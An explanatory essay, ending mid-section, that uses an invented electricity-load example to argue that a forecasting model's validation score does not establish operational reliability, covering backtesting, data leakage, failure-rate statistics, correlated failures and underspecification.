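# Is validation accuracy enough to certify a forecasting system as reliable in operation?

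## What does a validation score measure, and what is operational reliability?

Forecasting means estimating a future quantity from past data. Electricity companies forecast demand, shops forecast sales, and weather services forecast temperatures, and people commit money or equipment based on these forecasts. A forecasting model is a fitted function that turns past data into a prediction. Before relying on a model, an organisation normally tests it on past data that its builders withheld from fitting. The validation score is the model's average error or accuracy on the withheld data, and organisations often approve a model because its score is good.

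Operational reliability is the probability that a whole forecasting system performs as required, for a stated period, under stated operating conditions. An invented example shows how much it can differ from a validation score. Each day a utility forecasts the next day's electricity load (its customers' demand for power) as a single figure, typically around 1,000 megawatts (MW). It schedules its power stations to match and keeps a reserve that can cover an error of up to 50 MW. A failure is a day on which the forecast error exceeds the reserve. When the utility tested the model on 365 days of cleaned historical data, the average error was 2% and there were no failures. In live use, the system has six failures a year.

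### Fitting, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes how they fit several candidate models to a training set, compare them on a validation set, and evaluate the chosen model on a test set. They need the test set because the best result among several candidates is partly luck, so the chosen model's result on the validation set tends to overstate its accuracy. Results on both the validation and test sets count as validation scores, since neither set was used to fit the models.

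For many machine-learning tasks, developers choose the withheld data at random. This causes problems with a time series, a sequence of measurements in order of time, because each measurement resembles its neighbours. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) shows this with data recorded once a second on a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Under a random 80:20 split, the training set included the seconds just before and after nearly every test record, so a model could score well by interpolating between them. Training and test scores stayed close for all six models. When the earliest 80% of records were used for training and the last 20% for testing, the two scores diverged sharply for the tree-based ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a random split could also put every Sunday in the test set, leaving none in the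 training data.

A backtest keeps the data in chronological order. The utility's model is trained on data up to 31 December and forecasts the load for 1 January. The developers record the error, add the actual load for 1 January to the data, and have the model forecast 2 January, and so on for 365 days. They may refit the model at every step or just supply the newest readings, and they may let the training data grow or drop the oldest day each time they add a new one. Forecasters call this a rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the last date in the data available to the model. Using a single cut-off date takes less computation, but Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a shift of level in the data can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

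Data leakage is the use in training of information that the model would not have in operation. It can enter unnoticed through a summary statistic. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a "day-ahead" model that uses averages over the whole current day, so it cannot run until midnight, after the staff who need it have gone home. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured another leak, which occurs when developers cut a series into input sequences before splitting it into training and test data. For a type of neural network common in forecasting, this leak changed the error by 0.16% under a simple two-way split and by 3.68% under tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. The effect was small and came from one basic set-up, but it grew when the model had to forecast further ahead.

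Random splits are sometimes valid. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2022) argue that ordinary cross-validation is legitimate for forecasting problems as machine-learning practitioners usually set them up. Hewamalage and colleagues give the conditions: the model uses only past values of the series, it fits well enough that successive errors are uncorrelated, and the statistical properties of the series stay constant. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that random and time-ordered evaluation agreed on foreign-exchange data, and that random splits were adequate for typical benchmark datasets with no structure in time. Electricity load varies with the season and the weather, so the utility was right to run a backtest, although a backtest cannot include changes that have not happened yet.

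### Averages and worst days

The error on a given day is the actual value minus the forecast. Two ways of averaging it over n days are in common use:

Mean absolute error (MAE) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Mean squared error (MSE) = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

Take three days and two models, with all figures in megawatts.

| Day | Actual load | Model A forecast | Model A error | Model B forecast | Model B error |
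|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 960 | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,020 | −20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 20 | 960 | 60 |

Model A has an MAE of (20 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 20 MW, and Model B has an MAE of (0 + 0 + 60) / 3 = 20 MW. Both are 2% of the average load. With a reserve of 50 MW, Model A never fails, but Model B fails on the third day because its 60 MW error exceeds the reserve.

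The squared measure does separate the two models, at 400 for Model A and 1,200 for Model B, because squaring gives a large miss more weight, but it is still an average. Zhu, in the textbook chapter *Governing Forecasts Over Time*, objects that a few big shocks can dominate squared measures, which makes it hard to tell rare events from a deeper fault in the model's structure. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a model fitted to minimise squared error targets the mean of the possible outcomes, while one fitted to minimise absolute error targets the median. Neither approach is designed to keep the error on the worst day small.

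Over a year, the bad days affect the average even less. Suppose the utility's live system misses by 20 MW on each of 359 ordinary days and by 100 MW on each of its six failure days. The MAE is (359 × 20 + 6 × 100) / 365, or about 21.3 MW. A manager who watched only the average error would see it rise from 2.0% to 2.1%.

For someone with a particular use in mind, the spread of a forecast's errors is much more useful than their mean. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) compares two ways of forecasting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. When today's high is used as the forecast, 90% of actual temperatures fall within 14°F of it. For the US National Weather Service's forecasts, 90% fall within 6°F. These ranges still don't limit the error on the other 10% of days, about 36 a year, which could include all six of the days that cause the utility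 trouble.

Averages also ignore the order of errors. Zhu describes a fictional retailer whose average forecast error stays moderate while sales have begun to exceed the forecast week after week, leaving the shelves short of stock. The same errors in any other order would give the same score.

### What the definition of reliability adds

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which defines an item as reliable if it can do what its users require of it "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A validation score of 2% doesn't specify a requirement, a period of guaranteed performance, or any operating conditions beyond those in the dataset.

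The operational requirement sets the size of error that counts as a failure, which for the utility is 50 MW. A neighbouring utility with the same model and load but a reserve of 120 MW would have had no failures on the six bad days, and its validation score would be identical. The National Research Council makes such a threshold part of validation, which it treats as a check that reality lies within some tolerance of the prediction, with the tolerance set by the intended use. The ISO definition of validation that NIST quotes also calls for evidence that "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Measuring average error on held-out data is also called validation, but it is a weaker check because it does not test whether the errors are small enough for the intended use.

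The period matters because small daily risks add up. Six failures in 365 days is a chance of about 1.6% a day. If that chance is the same every day and the days are independent, the probability of no failure is 98.4% for one day, 61% for thirty days and roughly 0.2% for a year. All three figures describe the same system, so a bare claim that it is "98% reliable" means very little. (Independence is a convenient assumption. A broken sensor that stays broken can spoil several days in a row.)

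A system with the live failure rate would get through the 365-day backtest without a failure about once in 400 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the clean record. More likely the conditions differed, and the obvious candidate is the data cleaning. Before the backtest, engineers had filled gaps in the historical data and corrected the readings of stuck sensors, whereas the live system gets the raw feed. Each backtest forecast used only readings from earlier dates, but in a repaired form that nobody had on the day of the forecast.

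NIST asks for accuracy tests on data "representative of conditions of expected use". It is hard to know how far a result carries beyond the test conditions. The National Research Council gives the example of a model that has correctly predicted drop times for a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 metres. It is unclear whether to trust the model for a softball dropped from 100 metres. A softball is within the range of sizes and densities already tried, but its surface is different and the height is new. The Council says that a rigorous mathematical definition of a model's "domain of applicability" remains an unsolved problem. The utility faces much the same uncertainty in its first summer of record heat.

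Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a similar list from the engineering side. They argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. Theirs is a perspective paper, so it rests on engineering convention rather than an experiment. Zhu uses "reliability" more loosely, for a judgment about whether a forecast still supports sound decisions. That is sensible advice for a manager, but it doesn't define anything an examiner could count.

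### Faults, failures and the system around the model

The vocabulary for how systems go wrong comes from computer engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event in which the service delivered departs from correct service, and a fault as the cause that someone establishes or supposes for it. A fault can lie dormant. Say the utility's temperature sensor freezes at 18°C on a mild Monday. The reading is close to the truth, and the forecasts stay good. On Friday the temperature reaches 33°C, air conditioners come on across the city, and the forecast is 100 MW too low. The fault dates from Monday and the failure from Friday. If an operator corrects Friday's forecast by hand, the fault is still there on Saturday. (Avižienis and colleagues also use "error" for the wrong internal state that a fault produces,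 here the frozen reading. It has nothing to do with forecast error.)

Validation rarely includes sensor failures. According to *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), standard evaluations of forecasters still emphasise error on held-out data collected when everything is working, although in industrial use the models run on data from sensors that can fail.

The sensor is part of the forecasting system but not of the model itself. The system includes the model, its data feeds, software, monitoring, fallbacks and the people who run it. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a real system built to help a grid operator plan outages. As new weather data and readings from grid equipment come in, software checks their quality, computes the model's inputs, retrains the model, tracks its performance and issues the forecasts.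 An ordinary validation score covers only one part of this system, the function the developers chose.

A system can also fail because of how its parts interact. Pan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant for maintenance crews that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the crew does the wrong thing, though no component seems to have failed when examined alone. People can also make a system more reliable than its components are on their own. If two utilities ran the same load model with the same score, but only one had somebody compare the temperature reading with the next town's every morning, that utility would have fewer failures.

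### Accurate and certified

Accuracy is a measured result, while certification is an authorized body's declaration, based on stated evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. A model can be very accurate without being certified, and a certificate can rest on little evidence. A certificate can also become outdated. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence supports a claim only for the exact configuration tested, so a change of model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects. A pipeline that retrains its own model on new data, as the outage planners' does, keeps changing the model after it has been approved.

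General standards for such a decision are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, which is meant to set out statistical metrics and a procedure, is coded as a working draft. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is under revision, and the current version leaves precise thresholds to human judgment. A utility following these documents would have to choose the 50 MW, the year and the operating conditions itself.

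## What would have to be true for a validation score to be enough?

The utility approved its load forecaster because the model had no failures in a 365-day backtest. To conclude from this that the system would be reliable in operation, it had to rely on five premises:

1. Operating conditions resemble the validation data.
2. The score measures the losses that matter to whoever uses the forecasts.
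3. The validation data contain enough independent cases to support the claimed failure rate.
4. The validation data did not guide the choice of model, and no information from the future leaked into it.
5. The system in operation is the one the developers tested.

If all five premises are true, a good validation result is evidence of reliability, but it supports only a limited claim. The utility could say with 95% confidence that, in conditions like those of the test year, this system would miss by more than 50 MW on at most about three days a year. It could not promise at most one failure in ten years, because 365 days are too few to show that. Since the live system fails six times a year, at least one of the premises was almost certainly false.

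### Conditions like those in the data

The same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from site to site. Like NIST, they want the test cases to represent the conditions of use.

Engineers describe those conditions with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input and how often each occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds the profile into its estimates of how often a classifier will be wrong, because reliability depends on how people use the software. The profile matters for forecasts too. Suppose the utility's model never fails on mild days but fails on one in twenty days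 above 33°C. It would fail about once every two years in a climate with ten such days a year, and about twice a year in a climate with forty, while its average error would hardly change.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, go further and argue that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation. Their subject is image recognition, where developers collect test pictures from search engines or their own cameras, so the pictures aren't a random sample of anything. But they allow that if a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. The utility's backtest looks more like the hospital's collection than like a set of downloaded pictures, since it covers every day of a year and nobody picked out the easy days. The weak point is the assumption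 that next year will resemble last year. We would need to measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when it doesn't.

### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

A forecast affects costs only through a decision rule, the fixed procedure that turns the forecast into an action. Suppose the utility runs a spare generator on any day when the forecast is above 1,050 MW. Here is how two models do over four days, with loads in megawatts.

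| Day | Actual load | Model C forecast | Generator under C | Model D forecast | Generator under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,052 | 1,052 | on | 1,051 | on |
| 2 | 1,048 | 1,048 | off | 1,051 | on |
| 3 | 1,052 | 1,052 | on | 1,051 | on |
| 4 | 1,048 | 1,048 | off | 1,051 | on |

Model C's forecasts are perfect. Model D's are off by 2 MW on average, and following them means running the generator on two days when it isn't needed, which wastes $1,000 of fuel a day. If switching the generator on and off is free, Model D costs $2,000 more than Model C. But suppose the generator is off at the beginning and each start or stop costs $3,000. Model C requires four switches, which cost $12,000, while Model D requires one, for a total of $5,000 including the wasted fuel. The less accurate model is the better choice whenever a switch costs more than about $670.

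Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, found the same reversal in an hourly traffic dataset. Each forecaster produced hourly risk scores, and a fixed rule issued alerts for the 249 highest. Kim calculated each forecaster's payoff by rewarding correct alerts and subtracting a penalty for switching. With no penalty, the most accurate forecaster, which reacted quickly to recent changes, also had the best payoff in all 100 seeds (repetitions with different random starting values). With a penalty of 0.5, it lost to a smoother forecaster in all 100 seeds, by 7.0 points on average, and with a penalty of 1 it lost by 24.7. It also lost in every seed under four other limits on the number of alerts and under two versions of a different alert rule.

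All hundred seeds gave the same result, but they come from one dataset that Kim uses to demonstrate a mechanism. Kim also applied a certification protocol to real data, including bike hire, electricity load, air quality and taxi demand, to see whether the same thing could be established elsewhere. Here, "certification" means establishing that the most accurate model is the wrong choice for a particular decision rule because of switching costs. Of 362 combinations of data, rule and penalty, 155 showed an apparent mismatch between the most accurate model and the one with the best payoff. Each mismatch then had to pass a series of gates, each of which rules out a rival explanation.

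| Gate | What a mismatch needs to pass | Mismatches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Free switching | The most accurate model also has the best payoff when switching costs nothing | 96 |
| Ties | The result survives when near-equal models count as tied | 2 |
| Uncertainty | A cautious confidence interval for the lost payoff lies entirely above zero | 32 |
| Recurrence | The reversal recurs in enough repetitions or splits of the data | 25 |

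None of the 155 passed every gate. Kim puts a blocked case into a category such as "objective mismatch" or "review needed". The case "is not declared safe", so this result does not support accuracy rankings.

The gate for free switching deserves particular caution. If two models already swap places when switching is free, switching costs can't be the cause, so Kim is right to block the case. But a utility has no reason to care whether switching costs are the cause. A model that tops the accuracy table and leads to worse decisions is a bad choice either way. Some of those 96 cases could be real mismatches, and others could be noise, since a blocked case never reaches the later gates. (A few may simply lack a result for free switching, which the gate also blocks.)

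The gates are good at stopping false alarms. Kim shuffled the winners at random 400 times, and no run produced a certified mismatch. But the gates also need a lot of data. The traffic case also failed when Kim cut it to 20 seeds or fewer, and it passed only from about 30. So a more accurate model can lead to much worse decisions, but this study doesn't show how often that happens. The utility doesn't need to know the general rate, because it can run its backtest forecasts through its own decision rule and add up what each model would have cost.

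That sum should also allow for the direction of errors. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) study software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. The shop has a legal problem if the software passes a 16-year-old as an adult, whereas an assistant has to come and check if it stops a 30-year-old. Similarly, a forecast that is 60 MW too low can leave the utility short of power, while one that is 60 MW too high mostly wastes fuel.

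### The rule of three

Even a score that counts exactly the right failures needs enough days behind it. Let p be the chance of failure on any one day, and assume the days are independent. The chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Rearranging it gives the rule of three: after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

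For the utility, the bound is 3/365, or about 0.8% a day, which is three failures a year. A system that averaged three failures a year would still have about a 5% chance of a clean backtest. "95% confidence" refers to that 5% chance, not to a 95% probability that the system meets the bound.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 a year | 365 | 1 |
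| More than 1 a year | 1,095 | 3 |
| More than 1 in 10 years | 10,950 | 30 |
| More than 1 in 100 years | 109,500 | 300 |

These figures hold only if there are no failures during the test. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the thirty years become 47.

The utility could learn more from its 365 days by using the size of each error as well as counting failures. If the worst error in the year was 20 MW, a failure at 50 MW seems less likely than if the worst error had been 49 MW. But to estimate a failure rate from error sizes, a statistician has to assume how quickly errors become rarer beyond the largest one observed, where the backtest has no data.

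### When failures come in spells

Heat waves last for days, and so do broken sensors. If failures come in spells, a clean year is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that makes the effect easy to calculate. It has two quantities: x is the overall chance of failure on a day, and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another the next day. The chance of n days without failure is then

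(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, yesterday's failure has no effect on today, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A higher λ means longer spells, lasting 1/(1 − λ) days on average. For a system that fails on an average of three days a year, the formula gives these results:

| Pattern of failures | λ | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent days | 0.008 | 5% |
| Spells of 2 days on average | 0.5 | 22% |
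| Spells of 5 days on average | 0.8 | 54% |

If failures come in five-day spells, this system is more likely than not to pass a one-year backtest, because most years contain no spell. The 95% upper bound after a year without failures rises from three failure days a year to about 14. The time needed to rule out more than one failure day in ten years rises from thirty years to roughly 150.

In the extreme case λ is 1, and a system that succeeds once goes on succeeding for the rest of the test. Salako and Zhao show that a system with a failure rate worse than 1 in 10,000 could then be 99.99% certain to pass, however long the test. They note that a real test can come close to this extreme if the test cases are all too easy or the check for failures is faulty. The utility's test cases were too easy because its data had been repaired, and ten thousand more days of that data would never have produced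 a failure from a stuck sensor.

The model does not account for seasons, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Failures that cluster in one part of the year need a different calculation, and a load forecaster that performs poorly in hot weather probably has such failures.

### Very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a load forecaster. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of civil aircraft, which are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

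Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, one copy on test would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure is a very poor basis for an estimate.

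An alternative is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years of running time.

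Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In one command-and-control system, between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A better statistical model can't solve this problem, because the failures that would supply the information haven't happened.

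The utility's target of one failure in ten years is about 11,000 times less demanding than one in a billion hours, but demonstrating it still takes thirty years without a failure. Butler and Finelli mention a possible exception for slow systems. If a system handles only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, even the billion-hour target takes only 1.3 years to test. They set such systems aside because they usually aren't real-time systems, but a daily forecaster fits this description. The utility could run its model through thirty years of historical data in an afternoon.

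The utility would need thirty years of recorded loads to check the forecasts against, but the early years would describe a city with fewer air conditioners and hardly any rooftop solar panels. The longer the record, the less it resembles the conditions in which the system will run. The utility could instead pool one year from each of thirty similar utilities, but a single heat wave could hit many of them at once, so the thirty years would not be independent.

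### Evidence from outside the tests

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with other evidence, such as an inspection of the code and the past performance of similar systems. The usual objection is that the assessor must supply a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate before testing), and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too favourable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the result is the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

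Suppose the forecasting software has a long record at other utilities, and on that basis the assessor is 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 100 years. The target is at most one failure in ten years. With independent failure-free days, the most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly one failure in 100 years and the other 10% just above one in ten years. After n clean days, the confidence that the system meets its target is

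θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is 0.9, ε is 1/36,500 and b is 1/3,650. This reaches 95% after about 3,030 days, or a little over eight years. With initial confidence of 75% it takes about twenty years. (A Bayesian 95% is a direct statement of belief about the failure rate, so it isn't quite the same quantity as the 95% in the rule of three.)

So other evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, as long as it is good. A hunch does not justify cutting thirty years of testing to eight, and 90% confidence in a rate of one failure per century would be hard to justify from any forecaster's track record.

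Under this method, if the assessor doubts that the days are independent, confidence rises as clean days accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. This happens because an endless clean record is likely if the system is very reliable, but even more likely if the test can't reveal failures. Salako and Zhao find an exception for systems simple enough to have no faults, such as some reactor protection software. A clean record can't undermine confidence in these systems, although it may never produce certainty. If the assessor starts 70% sure that the system is perfect and gives a 5% chance to strongly linked failures, confidence levels off at about 93%. The exception doesn't apply to load forecasters, because no forecaster is perfect.

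In some of their scenarios, a test with a few failures eventually gives more confidence than a test with none, because isolated failures show that the test can detect failures. A backtest with one or two explained failures might therefore have served the utility better than its suspiciously clean one.

Analysing the program itself can also reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines mathematical proof with random sampling. In its example, a solver proves that a safety monitor behaves correctly on all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of those expected. Only the remaining inputs need sampling, and each run on them is 176 times as informative as a run on a randomly chosen input. On programs whose failures were rare but concentrated in a few regions, the paper's tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

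This would help the utility less than the makers of a safety monitor. Ray and Thakkar define failure by the program's output, whereas a forecast fails when it differs too much from the actual load, which depends on things the utility can't prove from the code, such as how many people will turn on their air conditioning. The utility could still prove that a missing temperature reading never produces a forecast of zero.

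### Selection and leakage

All these calculations assume that the utility tested one model, chosen beforehand, but developers usually try many. Suppose they try twenty, each with a true failure rate of three a year. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean backtest. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one backtest is clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developers would then pick that model, and the manager would see a perfect record. In practice the models would tend to miss on the same difficult days, which lowers the chance, but the risk is still large enough to justify keeping a separate test set.

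The definition of failure can cause the same trouble. If the utility chose a 50 MW reserve because the worst error in the backtest was 48 MW, the backtest was certain to show zero failures. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues raise this problem with their own method, which sets the age threshold after the test at the lowest value that catches every under-18. In a simulation with 60 minors, the threshold was 23.4 years. In another with 600, it was 26.9 because the software had badly overestimated one person's age. The first threshold would have let that person through. They suggest developers could name the threshold before the test, and the utility could do the same with its reserve.

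Leakage of future information also makes a record look better than it should. Careful splitting by date prevents the kinds described earlier, but it isn't enough for pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos and Moirai, which developers have already trained on large collections of time series.

Suppose the utility downloads a model of this kind and backtests it on last year, correctly supplying only earlier readings for each date. If the model's training data covers last year, the model may already have learned from the outcomes it is being tested on. This can happen even if the utility has never published its own load, because a neighbouring utility's figures for the same heat wave would contain much of the same information. Running the backtest in date order doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the data the utility feeds into the model.

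The simplest protection is to test only on dates after the model's training data end. Kim notes that two benchmarks, ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, reduce the risk by using questions about events that have not happened yet. A utility can get the same protection from a shadow run, in which it records forecasts on live data without acting on them.

If the training data ended 60 days ago, the utility has only 60 usable days for the test. If the model has no failures in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the daily failure rate, or about 18 failures a year. The utility may have to choose between a long test that may overlap the training data and a short one that proves very little. If the supplier won't disclose the training data, the utility can't tell how much of the test overlaps.

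### Changes after the test

When a system fails, engineers fix it, and the old test result may not apply to the fixed version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of improving software assume either that fixes work or that their effects average out. But a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure, which is discouraging for a utility that needs thirty years without failure.

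Regular retraining seems to make the problem worse. If the utility refits its model every month, no fitted model runs for more than about 30 days, and 30 days without a failure only put an upper bound of 10% on the daily failure rate. The utility can reasonably deal with this by testing the retraining procedure instead of each fitted model. A backtest that refits the model at every step, on the schedule the utility will use in operation, measures how well the procedure works over the whole year. The result applies only while the code, settings and data sources stay the same, so it would no longer apply if someone changed the weather supplier.

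The utility violated this premise before it had changed anything, because it tested the model on repaired data and then ran it on the raw feed. It should either backtest the model on the raw readings as they originally arrived or repair the live readings the same way before each forecast.

### How much accuracy is necessary

Accuracy is still necessary. Most forecasting systems have, or could have, a simpler fallback forecaster for when the main model can't be trusted. The utility's might repeat the load from the same day last week. If this fallback failed on 20 days a year and the main model failed on 25, the utility would do better to use the fallback all the time, however closely it monitored the main model or quickly it repaired it. To be worth running, the main model has to do better than the fallback on the losses that matter, in the conditions where the utility plans to use it. It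 doesn't have to be better in all conditions. On a day when the temperature sensor freezes, for example, the fallback may well be better because it doesn't use temperature.

It is much easier to show that the model is better than the fallback of copying last week than to show that its failure rate is low. Both forecasters can run through the same backtest, and only the days on which exactly one of them fails help show which is better. If the fallback fails on 20 days and the main model on none, all 20 favour the main model. If the two were equally good and the days independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if the 20 days were really five separate spells of bad weather, the chance would be 1 in 32. A year of data is therefore enough to show that the model is better, even though it can't rule out three failures a year.

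A forecaster doesn't need the highest accuracy score to work well in operation. In Kim's traffic case, the smoother forecaster never had the best score, but once switching was penalized, its forecasts led to the better choice in all 100 seeds.

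## Do accurate forecasters stay accurate when inputs break or conditions change?

The utility's load forecaster had no failures on a year of repaired data, but it fails six times a year on the raw feed. A different model might have done better. If the most accurate models also tend to perform best with bad data and new conditions, the utility can use validation scores to choose between candidates, even though it can't get a failure rate from them. The evidence is mixed. Accuracy rankings often hold after a moderate change in conditions, but they are almost no help in predicting which model will do best when the input data badly misrepresent what is happening.

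### Models with the same score

Suppose all the hot days in the utility's test year fell in July and August. One model could learn that load is high in those months, and another that load is high when it's hot. Both would have an average error of 2%. Then a heat wave arrives in May, and the load reaches 1,100 MW. The temperature-based model forecasts 1,090 MW, while the calendar-based model forecasts 980 MW, an error of 120 MW, which is far more than the reserve.

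D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on withheld data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The early data therefore reveal the difference between β and 1/D, but neither value separately. The standard formula for the peak of such an epidemic shows how much this matters:

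| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

All three versions of the epidemic model fit the first weeks equally well. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two versions with identical fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the fitting procedure's starting value determined which one it produced. The simulated data came from the same kind of model they were fitting, so a wrong choice of model can't explain the result. Withholding some of the early data for validation wouldn't have helped distinguish the versions. Epidemiologists address this with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

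Large neural networks with nearly the same validation accuracy can also differ widely when their inputs are degraded. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those results follow a bell curve, the best copy got about 25% of the pixelated images right and the worst about 14%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The spread between copies depended on the type of change, and for brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

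Simple models are also vulnerable. The same paper built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. They differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used. All had similar accuracy on British people, but their accuracy on other groups varied much more. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135. (A rank correlation compares two orderings: 1 means they are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.)

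The utility could check for this with little effort by retraining its model with twenty random seeds and comparing the forecasts for a 38°C day. If they range from 1,150 to 1,300 MW, the validation score doesn't determine how the model behaves in extreme heat. Agreement would be less informative, because all twenty models could share the same defect. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees and can't forecast a load higher than the highest in its training data. If that maximum was 1,180 MW and record heat pushes the load to 1,260 MW, the forecast will be at least 80 MW too low whatever the seed.

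Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that accuracy under familiar conditions can't guide the choice of a model for new ones without further assumptions. They look for underspecification by training several models together, with a penalty that pushes each to rely on different features of the input. If the models still reach similar accuracy, the data have not determined which features matter. Choosing between the models then requires either data from the new conditions or knowledge of the subject. The utility's engineers have some of this knowledge, since they know that people turn on air conditioning because it is hot, whatever the month.

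### Accuracy on the line

A large body of evidence seems to point the other way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data that differed in some way. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch out the values near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line.

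| Familiar data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | A new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

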